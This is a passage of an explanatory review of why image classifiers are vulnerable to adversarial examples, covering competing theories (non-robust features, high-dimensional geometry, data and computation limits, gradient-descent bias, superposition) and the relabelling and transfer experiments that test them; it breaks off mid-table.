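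Putting a dog in front of the "cat" camera would distinguish the fur texture from the grain, because only the texture would change. The grain stops being informative once both cameras photograph both animals, but the fur texture remains informative on any camera sharp enough to record it. An attacker who edits the file can exploit either feature, because neither edit changes people's answers.

Whether such a pattern is strictly a spurious correlate depends on how the labels are produced. If annotators see only the photograph, neither the grain nor the texture is a spurious correlate, because no hidden condition links the image to the label. If annotators also know where each picture was taken, the grain is a spurious correlate, because the location influences both the grain and their answers. If they saw the animal itself, the fine texture would also be a spurious correlate, even though the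 animal causes it.

Robust features can also mislead. Blue water behind a ship is easy to see and survives any small perturbation, but it is not part of the ship. A small perturbation budget therefore separates features by how easily they can be changed, not by whether they belong to the object.

Some evidence suggests that non-robust features are more likely to be faint effects of the object than camera quirks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs* left open how robust and non-robust features are related, and *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that they draw on the same underlying patterns. A classifier trained on data in which only non-robust features were useful still scored well above chance on test images in which only robust features were useful. Sensor grain is unlikely to produce this result. However, the shared patterns could include backgrounds such as the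 blue water, so the experiment doesn't show that all of them come from the object.

### Goh's objection: mixtures of good and useless features

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, points out that the definition covers two very different cases. For a linear feature, which is a weighted sum of pixel values, robust usefulness splits into two terms:

robust usefulness = correlation with the label − ε × (largest shift per unit of perturbation) / (standard deviation over the data)

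Goh computed both terms for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, using the principal directions of variation in the images as features. Fine-grained, high-frequency directions were less useful and less robust than coarse ones, and no direction was clearly both useful and non-robust. Goh then built useful, non-robust features by adding up many fragile, nearly useless directions, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, and by mixing one robust, useful feature with one fragile, useless one.

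Suppose the robust feature has a usefulness of 0.90, which falls to 0.84 under attack, and the useless one has a usefulness of 0, which falls to −2. If the two are uncorrelated, their rescaled sum has a usefulness of (0.90 + 0)/√2, or 0.64. An adversary who can attack both parts at once reduces this to (0.84 − 2)/√2, or −0.82. The sum meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, but all of its predictive power comes from the robust part and nearly all of its fragility from the useless part. An attack on the sum mostly changes the useless part, which carries no evidence about the label and which a classifier could drop without losing accuracy.

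In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted that their definition allows such mixtures, but replied that their relabelled-dataset experiments rule them out as the main explanation, because a network trained on perturbations of useless parts would fail on ordinary images. The experiments support the claim that fragile evidence exists, but the definition alone does not distinguish it from a contaminated robust feature. According to Goh, finding a definition that does is an open problem.

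### Geometry in high dimensions

Other theories explain fragility without assuming that the data contain fragile features. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four mutually exclusive possibilities: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

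The argument that none exists relies on *concentration of measure*, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any large region. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, apply it to a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. If a region covers at least half of the sphere, the share of points farther than ε from it is at most

√(π/8) · exp( −(n − 1)ε²/2 )

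For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, that is about one point in seven million. If the classifier assigns a class no more than half of the sphere, the rest is a large region, so nearly every point is within 0.1 of a point that gets a different answer. The argument holds for every classifier, however it was trained, even one that makes no ordinary mistakes. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) proves a similar result for a wider range of spaces, but only for classifiers with some ordinary errors.

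The weak point of most inevitability theorems is the assumption that the data are spread out. The bound for a class must be multiplied by the class's highest density relative to an even spread, so it becomes uninformative if the images are concentrated in tiny regions. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated in this way. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured this concentration by shrinking the same photographs to several resolutions. As resolution increased, the volume that each class occupied shrank exponentially, contrary to the theorems' assumption, yet attacks became easier. The paper leaves open whether the cause is the data combined with the geometry, or the design of the networks.

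Shafahi and colleagues had already found that dimension alone does not determine the limit. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier. The ℓ2 size of the image also doubles, so the task becomes no more fragile. Ordinary networks did become more fragile on the enlarged digits, but adversarially trained ones followed the predicted doubling, which suggests that training caused the added fragility. Even after adversarial training, CIFAR-10 classifiers were still far more fragile than classifiers for digits with about as many pixel values, so image complexity seems to matter too.

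*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) instead attributes adversarial examples to the high dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to one concept. It proposes lowering that dimension to remedy them.

### Too little data or too little computation

A shortage of data can make a predictor fragile even along directions that carry no evidence. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) study a linear predictor whose inputs have one informative coordinate and d irrelevant ones. The predictor is a combination of its training examples, so it includes their irrelevant components. Suppose d is 10,000, the informative coordinate has a variance of 1,000 and each irrelevant one has a variance of 1. After a single training example, the best such predictor has a test error only 1% as large as that of always guessing zero. Random variation along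 the direction of the irrelevant components typically moves its prediction by about 0.1. But an adversary can change the input along that direction by a tenth of a typical input's length and move the prediction by about 1, which is one standard deviation of the label. Training on more examples averages out the irrelevant components, but the sensitivity falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples.

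Bubeck and colleagues doubt that a shortage of data is the main obstacle to robustness. They prove that, under a standard assumption about the data, a modest number of examples is enough to identify a robust classifier if one exists, although the search may take exponential time. They also construct a task where computation is the obstacle. A simple linear rule classifies ordinary inputs well. A robust classifier also exists, but it needs information hidden in a few unknown directions. The two classes are well separated within those directions, yet many of their averages match those of Gaussian noise. An algorithm that learns only from averages over the data, as gradient descent in effect does, needs exponentially many averages to find the robust classifier.

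*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the hardness result to all efficient algorithms, under a standard cryptographic assumption. These results show that robust classifiers can be computationally hard to learn, but the tasks are artificial, and nobody has shown that photographs hide their robust features in this way. People classify photographs robustly, which suggests that a robust classifier exists but doesn't show how much computation is needed to learn one.

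### Gradient descent can choose a fragile classifier

Gradient descent can produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists and is easy to write down. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) first proved this for networks with one hidden layer and small training sets. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to large training sets. In the 2023 paper, the data form k clusters in d dimensions, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal to one another.

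With d = 10,000, k = 100 and exactly perpendicular centres, the centres are about 141 apart. A robust network has one hidden unit per cluster, active only near that cluster's centre. Changing this network's answer at a centre takes a perturbation of about 71, half the distance to the nearest other centre, and no classifier could do better at every centre. A linear classifier that adds up all the centres of one class and subtracts those of the other also labels every centre correctly. But a perturbation of length about 10 is enough to change its answer, because the perturbation can move the input along all 100 centre directions at once.

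Frei and colleagues prove that gradient descent with very small steps, once it fits the training data, converges towards networks that share this weakness. The perturbation that changes their predictions has a length of order √(d/k) instead of √d. The same perturbation, up to sign, works for nearly all inputs and on every network that training could converge to, whatever its width. This happens because training tends towards small weights for a given margin in the output score, and small weights do not guarantee that inputs lie far from the decision boundary.

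Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, show how the weakness develops during training. Each cluster is a robust feature by itself, but gradient descent makes each hidden unit represent an average of many cluster centres, which is a fragile feature. Li and colleagues prove that training the same kind of network to identify individual clusters, then merging the clusters into two classes, gives the best possible robustness up to a constant factor. Finer labels also improved robustness in experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The proofs cover only shallow networks and idealised clusters.

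### What would tell the explanations apart

| Explanation | Is there an accurate and robust classifier? | What should reduce fragility |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile evidence in the data | Perhaps not | Removing that evidence from the training data, or adversarial training |
| High-dimensional geometry | Only if each class occupies a tiny volume | A different task or a smaller budget, but no change in training |
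| Too little data | Yes | More examples |
| Limits on computation | Yes | No efficient method, even with more examples |
| Bias of gradient descent | Yes | Finer labels or a different training method, on the same images |

Finer labels should make a classifier more robust if gradient descent is averaging robust features, but they would not help in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, where no classifier is both highly accurate and robust. Li and colleagues found that finer labels improved robustness on CIFAR-10, which suggests that averaging causes some of the fragility there.

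The explanations also differ on what a perturbation contains. Separately trained networks should respond similarly to a perturbation that alters evidence present in the data, but not to one that exploits an accident of one network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations of the second kind, which do not transfer between networks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common such perturbations are by training four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starting points and checking whether the copies also reacted to each successful attack. When perturbations were kept small, a sizable share of the attacks barely affected the copies, but when larger ones were allowed, most attacks changed the copies' outputs too. Random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes undid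 about 86% of the attacks that Crawford and colleagues had built not to transfer, while ordinary attacks kept their chosen label about 95% of the time under the same changes.

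## Experiments on training data: can a model learn from the invisible changes alone?

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations contain patterns that predict the labels of ordinary photographs. They built training sets in which only the perturbation agrees with the label. A new network trained on these sets should learn to classify ordinary photographs if the perturbations contain such patterns, but should learn nothing useful from them if they only exploit accidents of the attacked network.

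### Training on images with the wrong label

For CIFAR-10, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer convolutional network, on the ordinary training set.
2. Pick a target class for each training image.
3. Run 100 steps of projected gradient descent to make the network assign the image to the target class, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
4. Throw away the image's true label and label it with the target class.
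5. Train a new network on these images and labels in the ordinary way.
6. Test the new network on untouched test images with their true labels.

If the attack spreads a change of ℓ2 length 0.5 evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value moves by about 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. To people, the new training set therefore looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels, such as a clear picture of a cat labelled "ship".

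Ilyas and colleagues made two versions of the training set. In the random-target set, they drew each target class at random. In the fixed-target set, the target was always the next class in CIFAR-10's list, so they labeled every cat "deer" and every deer "dog". They repeated both on restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs sorted into nine broad animal classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on untouched CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on untouched restricted ImageNet test images |
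|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The networks also scored 55% with random targets and 44% with fixed ones on a separately collected set of test images, so they had not merely adapted to quirks of the usual test set. The test images were unperturbed, so whatever the networks learned from the perturbations must also occur in natural photographs and predict the true label there.

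### Why the fixed-target result is stronger

With random targets, the visible content of an image is uncorrelated with its new label, since pictures of cats carry all ten labels equally often. But the attack may also push robust features slightly towards the target. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an adversary can change by 0.1. If the label "cat" is coded as +1 and "dog" as −1, the average of feature times label is 0 under random labels, and rises to 0.1 after the attack has moved each value by 0.1 towards its new label. A network could learn from this faint correlation that higher values mean "cat", and it would then classify every untouched cat and dog correctly using a robust feature rather than a fragile one.

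Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much could leak in this way. Goh trained a new linear classifier on the random-target set using only ten linear features, one per class, taken from a robust linear classifier. This classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images, so leaked robust features could account for a good part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total matches the restricted ImageNet result.) This is only a lower bound on the leakage, because a deep network might use leaked features that a linear classifier cannot.

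When each class is always given the same wrong label, the visible content misleads the network. If every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the average of feature times label is −1 before the attack and still −0.9 after it, so a network that relies on the feature will get every untouched image wrong. In the CIFAR-10 version, every picture labelled "cat" shows a bird. A network that learned the visible shapes would call test birds "cat" and test cats "deer", and would score close to zero. Goh's linear classifier scored 6.81% on this set, below chance. Leakage therefore cannot explain the 43.7%, which the network reached even though the robust features pointed to the wrong classes.

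Ilyas and colleagues checked which of the two signals their network had followed. Its answers matched the true labels of 43.7% of test images and the shifted labels of 16.2%. They also built a fixed-target set by attacking an adversarially trained network, whose answers rarely change under small perturbations. A network trained on that set matched the true labels of only 5.8% of test images and the shifted labels of 65.5%. The useful signal disappeared when the attacked network made little use of non-robust features.

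However, the balance between the signals depends on the attack. Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with an 18-layer network. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the new network matched the true labels for 23.7% of test images and the shifted labels for 40.4%. With an ℓ2 limit of 2.5, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. The fragile evidence was enough to beat chance in both cases, but networks do not always rely on it more than on the visible shapes.

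Nakkiran also argued that someone who can invisibly alter a correctly labelled CIFAR-10 training set could make the trained network call cats "bird" and dogs "deer". Shifting every label in the fixed-target set back by one place gives each image its correct label, so that only the invisible perturbation points to another class. This shift only renames the classes, so it doesn't affect training, and about 43.7% of the network's answers would be shifted in the same way.

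### Could the labels be passing on what the first network knew?

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a model can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, replaced every training label with the network's own prediction, and kept only the 18,768 images it had misclassified. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. In another experiment, a network trained to read handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing as digits, so a dress might be labelled "8". A second network trained only on those pictures and labels classified 91.04% of real digits correctly.

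Wallace concludes that such training is a form of distillation, in which a second network learns what a first one has learned by imitating the first one's outputs, and that the relabelling experiments are a special case. Engstrom and colleagues agree that this is distillation, but reply that the second network must be learning features that predict the label, or it would fail on the test set. For example, a half-trained network that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse in a field as a frog, and the second network can learn the association from that mistake.

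Wallace's result weakens the intuition that a network can learn from a mislabelled set only through something hidden in the pixels, but it doesn't explain the fixed-target result. In Wallace's experiments, the labels came from the first network, so they could carry what it had learned to the second. In the fixed-target set, the labels followed a simple rule, so only the perturbations could carry that information.

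### Transfer between architectures

Fragile evidence in the data would explain why attacks transfer between networks, because the networks would learn to use the same evidence.

Ilyas and colleagues tested a prediction of this explanation on five architectures. They trained each one on the fixed-target set they had made with a ResNet-50. Separately, they trained each one on ordinary data and measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled it. Architectures that learned more from the fixed-target set were also fooled more often. This fits the idea that an architecture is vulnerable to transferred attacks to the extent that it learns the same fragile features as the model the attacks were made for.

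Five architectures is a small sample, and similar designs may share more than a sensitivity to the same evidence. Overlapping feature directions inside networks could explain transfer geometrically. The training method could also contribute, because Frei and colleagues proved that, for clustered data, gradient descent leads to networks that are vulnerable to the same perturbation. Transfer therefore shows that several networks share a weakness, but an experiment like relabelling is needed to show that the weakness involves evidence about the label.

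### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran built perturbations that fool one network without affecting others. The method uses the attacked network f and ten further networks f₁ to f₁₀, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Each step of the attack is

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) − α · ( ∇ₓ L(f, x(t), target) + average over i of ∇ₓ L(fᵢ, x(t), true label) ) ]

The first gradient moves the image towards the target class according to f, while the second keeps it in its true class according to the other ten networks. A pattern that is real evidence for the target class should shift the predictions of all eleven networks towards that class, so the second gradient removes it from the perturbation.

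With perturbations limited to an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255, the method still fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD). But only 0.8% of its perturbations produced the target label in a newly trained network not used in the attack, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

Nakkiran then made a fixed-target training set from these perturbations. A new network trained on it matched the true labels of 2.5% of test images and the shifted labels of 75.9%. It had learned to attach the wrong labels to the visible shapes and had learned nothing useful from the perturbations. So some small changes to ordinary images can fool a classifier without carrying evidence for another class. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and point out that it strengthens the link between transfer and what a model can learn from perturbations, since the new network learned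 nothing useful from perturbations that did not transfer.

A network can become fragile even when its training data contain no fragile evidence. Nakkiran generated CIFAR-10-sized images that were all black (−1) or all white (+1), added noise of up to 0.1 to every pixel, and gave 10% of the images wrong labels. A simple linear classifier separates the two classes even if an adversary changes each pixel by up to 0.9. Nakkiran then trained an 18-layer network on 10,000 of these images. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 per pixel were enough to reverse its prediction on almost every test image. Fitting the wrong labels required different outputs for nearly identical images, so the network's output changed steeply between them.

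### Sorting attacks by their effect on other networks

Both kinds of adversarial example exist, but Nakkiran had to design an attack specifically to produce the kind from which a model learns nothing. Crawford and colleagues investigated how often an ordinary attack produces that kind. They call adversarial examples "adversarial bugs" if they do not work by adding or removing features of the data.

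Their measure compares how four separately trained copies of the attacked network respond to an image before and after the attack. They average the copies' output probabilities and compute

score = (distance between the copies' average outputs for the original and the perturbed image) / (average distance between their outputs for clean images of the two classes)

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose an attack makes one network classify a cat as a dog. A score of 1 means that the attack changed the copies' outputs as much as they typically differ between a real cat and a real dog. A score near 0 means that their outputs barely changed, so the attack probably exploited a flaw specific to the one network. Dividing by the typical distance between real cats and dogs matters because more confident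 networks produce larger distances for any pair of images.

The table gives results for a CIFAR-10 network. Successful attacks that score below 0.10 count as bugs. The last two columns are for a network trained by sharpness-aware minimisation, which is explained below.

| ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy under attack, ordinary training | Bugs among successful attacks | Accuracy under attack, sharpness-aware | Bugs among successful attacks |
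|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

At a budget of 1/255, almost two thirds of the successful attacks on the ordinary network were bugs, and the rest changed the copies' outputs more clearly. At 8/255, the budget used in most published tests, the second kind made up 99.8%. The share of bugs at small budgets depends heavily on the cut-off between the two kinds. With a cut-off of 0.01 instead of 0.10, it falls to 23.1% at 1/255. Crawford and colleagues think that the two kinds lie on a continuous scale.

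Bugs are common at 8/255, since Nakkiran's method found one for nearly every image with that budget. The ordinary gradient search finds almost none because it ends up elsewhere with a budget that large. Crawford and colleagues suggest that predictive features influence the loss most during training, so the gradient tends to lead the attack towards them. An attack with a smaller budget often can't change those features enough, and succeeds only where a blind spot is close.

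The first of two checks on the measure was to repeat Nakkiran's training experiment. A new network trained on ordinary perturbations reached 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. Training on perturbations built to leave the copies unaffected gave 11.3% and 7.8%, or about chance.

The second check was the test with random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for those built to leave the copies unaffected. The network was trained on images changed in these ways, which would have favoured features that survive the changes, so an attack that uses those features should survive them too.

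### Removing the bugs without making the features robust

Bugs are easily disturbed because they lie in narrow dips of the loss. Moving an image in random directions raises the loss steeply if the image is a bug, but gently if it is an ordinary photograph or an adversarial example that alters data features.

Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that penalises steepness of a related kind. Adversarial training looks for the worst small change to the input, and this method looks for the worst small change to the network's weights:

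minimise over w the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over v with length below ρ of L(w + v, x, y) ]

Here w stands for the weights, v for a change to them, and ρ for the largest change considered. As the table above shows, the method cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. On photographs of house numbers, the share of bugs at 3/255 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%.

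If sharpness-aware training worked by making the network learn more robust features, an attacker would need larger perturbations to alter those features. Crawford and colleagues measured the smallest perturbation that altered them by following the gradients of the copies instead of those of the attacked network. On CIFAR-10, its average ℓ2 length was 0.38 after both ordinary and sharpness-aware training, and 1.61 after adversarial training. Sharpness-aware training had removed many of the bugs but left the features as fragile as before, which is why accuracy still fell to 7.5% at a perturbation size of 3/255.

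Adversarial training seems to protect against both. At a budget of 5/255, an adversarially trained network classified 78.8% of images correctly, and bugs were 42.8% of the successful attacks. At 32/255, its accuracy was 1.4%, and bugs were 3.5% of the successful attacks. The pattern was the same as for the ordinary network, but at much larger budgets.

### A training set meant to contain only robust features

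Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, removing the fragile evidence from the training images. If that evidence causes fragility, a network trained on the new images should be more robust, even without adversarial training of its own.

To make this "robustified" set, the researchers used the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network, whose values feed directly into the final classification. For each training image, they picked another training image at random and altered it by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same values in that layer as the first. They then gave the altered image the first image's label. Because they had picked the starting image without regard to that label, any features that the robust network ignores should be unrelated to the label in the new set. As a control, they repeated the steps with an ordinary network.

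| Training | Accuracy on untouched images | Accuracy at ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Accuracy at ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.49% to 48.20%. This rules out any claim that a particular architecture or optimiser makes networks fragile whatever the data. Adversarial training still does much better, and later tests made the gap look larger. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made their own robustified set and used AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. A network trained on that set was 18.93% accurate at an ℓ2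 budget of 0.5.

Crawford and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 61.6% for adversarial training and 2.0% for ordinary training on a robustified set, at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. This test is much harder than those in the table, because a perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, seven times the smaller budget in the table. At 3/255, the network trained on robustified images reached 42.2%, against 83.2% for adversarial training.

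Crawford and colleagues used their measure to test whether bugs could explain the fall to 2.0%, since the robustified set might remove fragile features without protecting against bugs. At 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks on the network scored below 0.10, so most of them altered features that its copies also responded to, rather than exploiting bugs. They then used the network to make a second robustified set by the same procedure. Its images looked like those of the control set and bore little visible resemblance to their labels. The network seems to have learned fragile features from images that were supposed to contain none.

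Crawford and colleagues explain this by proposing that robust features are built from many fragile ones. An adversarially trained network may recognise an ear by combining many faint cues in a way that no small perturbation can upset. An image that reproduces the ear also reproduces those cues, and a network trained in the ordinary way can use them separately. On this account, no choice of images can force a network to use only robust features, because what counts as a feature depends on how the network processes the image. The original experiment then shows that training data influence fragility, but not that editing images alone can separate robust from fragile evidence.

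### Do the features help with other kinds of training?

All these experiments train networks to predict labels. Li and colleagues argue that a truly useful feature should also help a network trained in other ways, so they tested three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal codes to two altered versions of the same picture. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise.

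The researchers applied each method to a robustified set and to a non-robust set made like the control set above. They then trained a linear classifier on the network's internal representations and tested it on ordinary images. To compare the methods, they divided each accuracy by what the same method achieved after training on the original images. Across ordinary supervised training and the three other methods, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for the robustified CIFAR-10 set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. The gap was wider for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Adversarial examples transferred well between three different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when those networks had the same architecture.

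Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. They compare these features to backdoors, meaningless patterns that someone plants in training images so that a network links them to a label. The comparison holds only in part, because non-robust features, unlike planted patterns, help to predict the labels of untouched photographs.

There is also a simpler reason the other methods might miss these patterns. Contrastive learning trains a network to ignore whatever differs between two altered versions of a picture, and a diffusion model learns to treat faint, noise-like patterns as noise. Neither objective does much to make a network keep a faint pattern that is useful mainly for predicting the label. The results are good evidence that a network's training objective determines whether it learns such patterns, but they don't show that the patterns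 are absent from the data.

### Medical images and unaltered photographs

The relabelling result extends beyond small photographs of animals and vehicles to medical images. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five collections of medical images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. On microscope images of tissue, a network trained only on relabelled adversarial examples reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 59.24%, where guessing would give 11%. On chest X-rays for detecting pneumonia, the balanced accuracy was 81.62%, where guessing would give 50%. Because the targets were random, part of this accuracy may come from the leakage of robust features that Goh measured.

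Another experiment compared two networks trained on the original images, one ordinarily and one adversarially, by testing both on images with added noise, blur, changed contrast and similar defects.

| Images | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Ordinary training, with defects | Adversarial training, with defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue under the microscope | 88.55% | 76.08% | 24.89% | 45.78% |
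| Retinal scans | 82.90% | 72.60% | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Discouraging non-robust features lowered performance on clean images of these two kinds by 10 to 12 percentage points and raised it on images with defects by 21 to 33 points. The pneumonia images were the only ones for which adversarial training did not give the best results on images with defects. Training a network on the defects themselves might have narrowed the gap, but Mouton and colleagues did not do this. A hospital that always uses the same scanner might reasonably prefer the ordinary network, but one that receives images from many sources might not.

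Non-robust features may sometimes mislead a network on unaltered photographs. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 images (10%), as one would expect if non-robust features usually help. But on 2,140 images (4.3%), only the adversarially trained network was right. The paper calls these images "jammed" and argues that non-robust features in them point to the wrong class.

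To test this, Zhang and colleagues removed fine detail from the images by filtering out high spatial frequencies. The ordinary network then classified 31.8% of the jammed images correctly. The rise from 0% is less striking than it looks, because they had selected images that the network got wrong, so any change in its answers could only raise the figure.

Other results in the paper suggest that many jammed images are borderline cases. Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 of the 2,140 images from the group and added 873 new ones. Networks of different architectures had few jammed images in common, typically less than 15% of their combined total. When Zhang and colleagues transplanted the fine detail of a jammed image into another photograph, the wrong label came with it only 0.17% of the time. They take this to mean that the fine detail misleads the network only in combination with the layout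 of its own image. It also means that nobody has isolated a misleading pattern that can be moved between images, as the relabelling experiments did for helpful patterns. Comparing two ordinary networks with different random starting points would show how many images fall into such a group through chance disagreement alone.

### From evidence in the data to individual attacks

The fixed-target experiment shows that standard attacks produce perturbations containing real evidence about labels, but it tests 50,000 perturbations together. If a third of them had been bugs, the new network could still have learned from the rest. Its 43.7% accuracy therefore does not show what share of attacks use the evidence, or whether any particular adversarial example does.

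Crawford and colleagues' score applies to single examples, but only if we assume that a feature of the data is whatever several copies of a network respond to. The copies share an architecture and a training method as well as their data, so any of these could cause a common response. Even a successful relabelling experiment doesn't explain why networks use the evidence in a fragile form. Gradient descent may have merged robust features into a fragile sum, as in the clustered data of Frei and colleagues. That sum would still predict the label, so perturbations along it would presumably teach a new network just as well.

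Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to features, or all fragility to the dataset. They claim that repairing the bugs in a network would not be enough to make it robust, because the fragile evidence would still be in the data. Nakkiran's black and white images show that a network that overfits wrong labels can be fragile even without such evidence, so removing it would not be enough either.

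## Experiments inside networks: overlapping features as a source of fragility

A network can become fragile on data that contain no fragile evidence by overfitting wrong labels, but also by storing more features than it can represent separately.

### Superposition and interference

A layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of m numbers, or a point in m-dimensional space. Much research on the insides of networks assumes that each feature, such as "fur" or "wheels", has its own direction in this space. The point is then the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the feature's activation, which is how strongly the feature is present. At most m directions can all be perpendicular, so if the layer represents more than m features, some of their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

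Stevinson and colleagues point out that it is normal for widely used models to have more possible outputs than numbers to represent them. ResNet-18, an image classifier, chooses among 1,000 classes using a layer of 512 numbers. The language model Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096 numbers.

To read off feature j, one projects the layer's state h onto the feature's direction vⱼ. If all directions have length 1, the result is

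vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The first term is the feature's own activation. The second is interference, the sum of the other features' activations, each weighted by how much that feature's direction overlaps with vⱼ.

Suppose a layer with 400 dimensions stores 1,001 features in random directions. Two such directions typically overlap by about 1/√400, or 0.05, so assume every overlap is +0.05 or −0.05. A photograph of a cat activates "cat" and nine other features at strength 1 and leaves "dog" at 0. The readout for "cat" is about 1, while the readout for "dog" is only about 0.16 in size, because ten contributions of 0.05 with random signs mostly cancel. The network can usually remove this error by subtracting a threshold such as 0.3 and setting negative results to zero.

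Suppose an adversary adds 0.06 to the activation of each of the roughly 500 features that overlap positively with "dog". The readout for "dog" goes up by 500 × 0.06 × 0.05 = 1.5, which is more than the 1 for "cat", even though the activation of "dog" itself is still 0.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same sum for linear classifiers, with weights instead of overlaps. The overlaps exist only because the layer is too narrow for its features, so on this account a wider layer could avoid them. The example assumes that the adversary can set activations directly, but a real adversary controls only the pixels and may be unable to produce every combination of activations.

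Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, first tied this arithmetic to adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress a list of feature values through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. Without superposition, the network reconstructs the first feature with the weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε here means a small overlap, so an adversary can alter the reconstructed first feature by changing the other features. When input changes were limited to a tenth of the average input's length, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More data may not help, because when each feature is rarely active, overlap can be the best solution even with unlimited data. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much of real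 networks' fragility comes from superposition.

### A task with a computable true class

Stevinson and colleagues studied superposition in their artificial task, where they can recompute the true class, the one with the most evidence, after every attack. Each of the k classes has several amounts of evidence between 0 and 1, many of them zero. The network has two linear steps,

h = Wₑ x and z = W_d h

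where x is the input, h is a bottleneck of m numbers, and z holds one score per class. Since m is smaller than k, the class directions have to overlap. The networks still pick the right class more than 95% of the time.

One arrangement they discuss has three classes in two dimensions, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1)/√2. Each class has a single amount of evidence. The table shows the effect of adding a little evidence for the third class to an input of the second class.

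| | First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Score before | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
| Evidence after | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Score after | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

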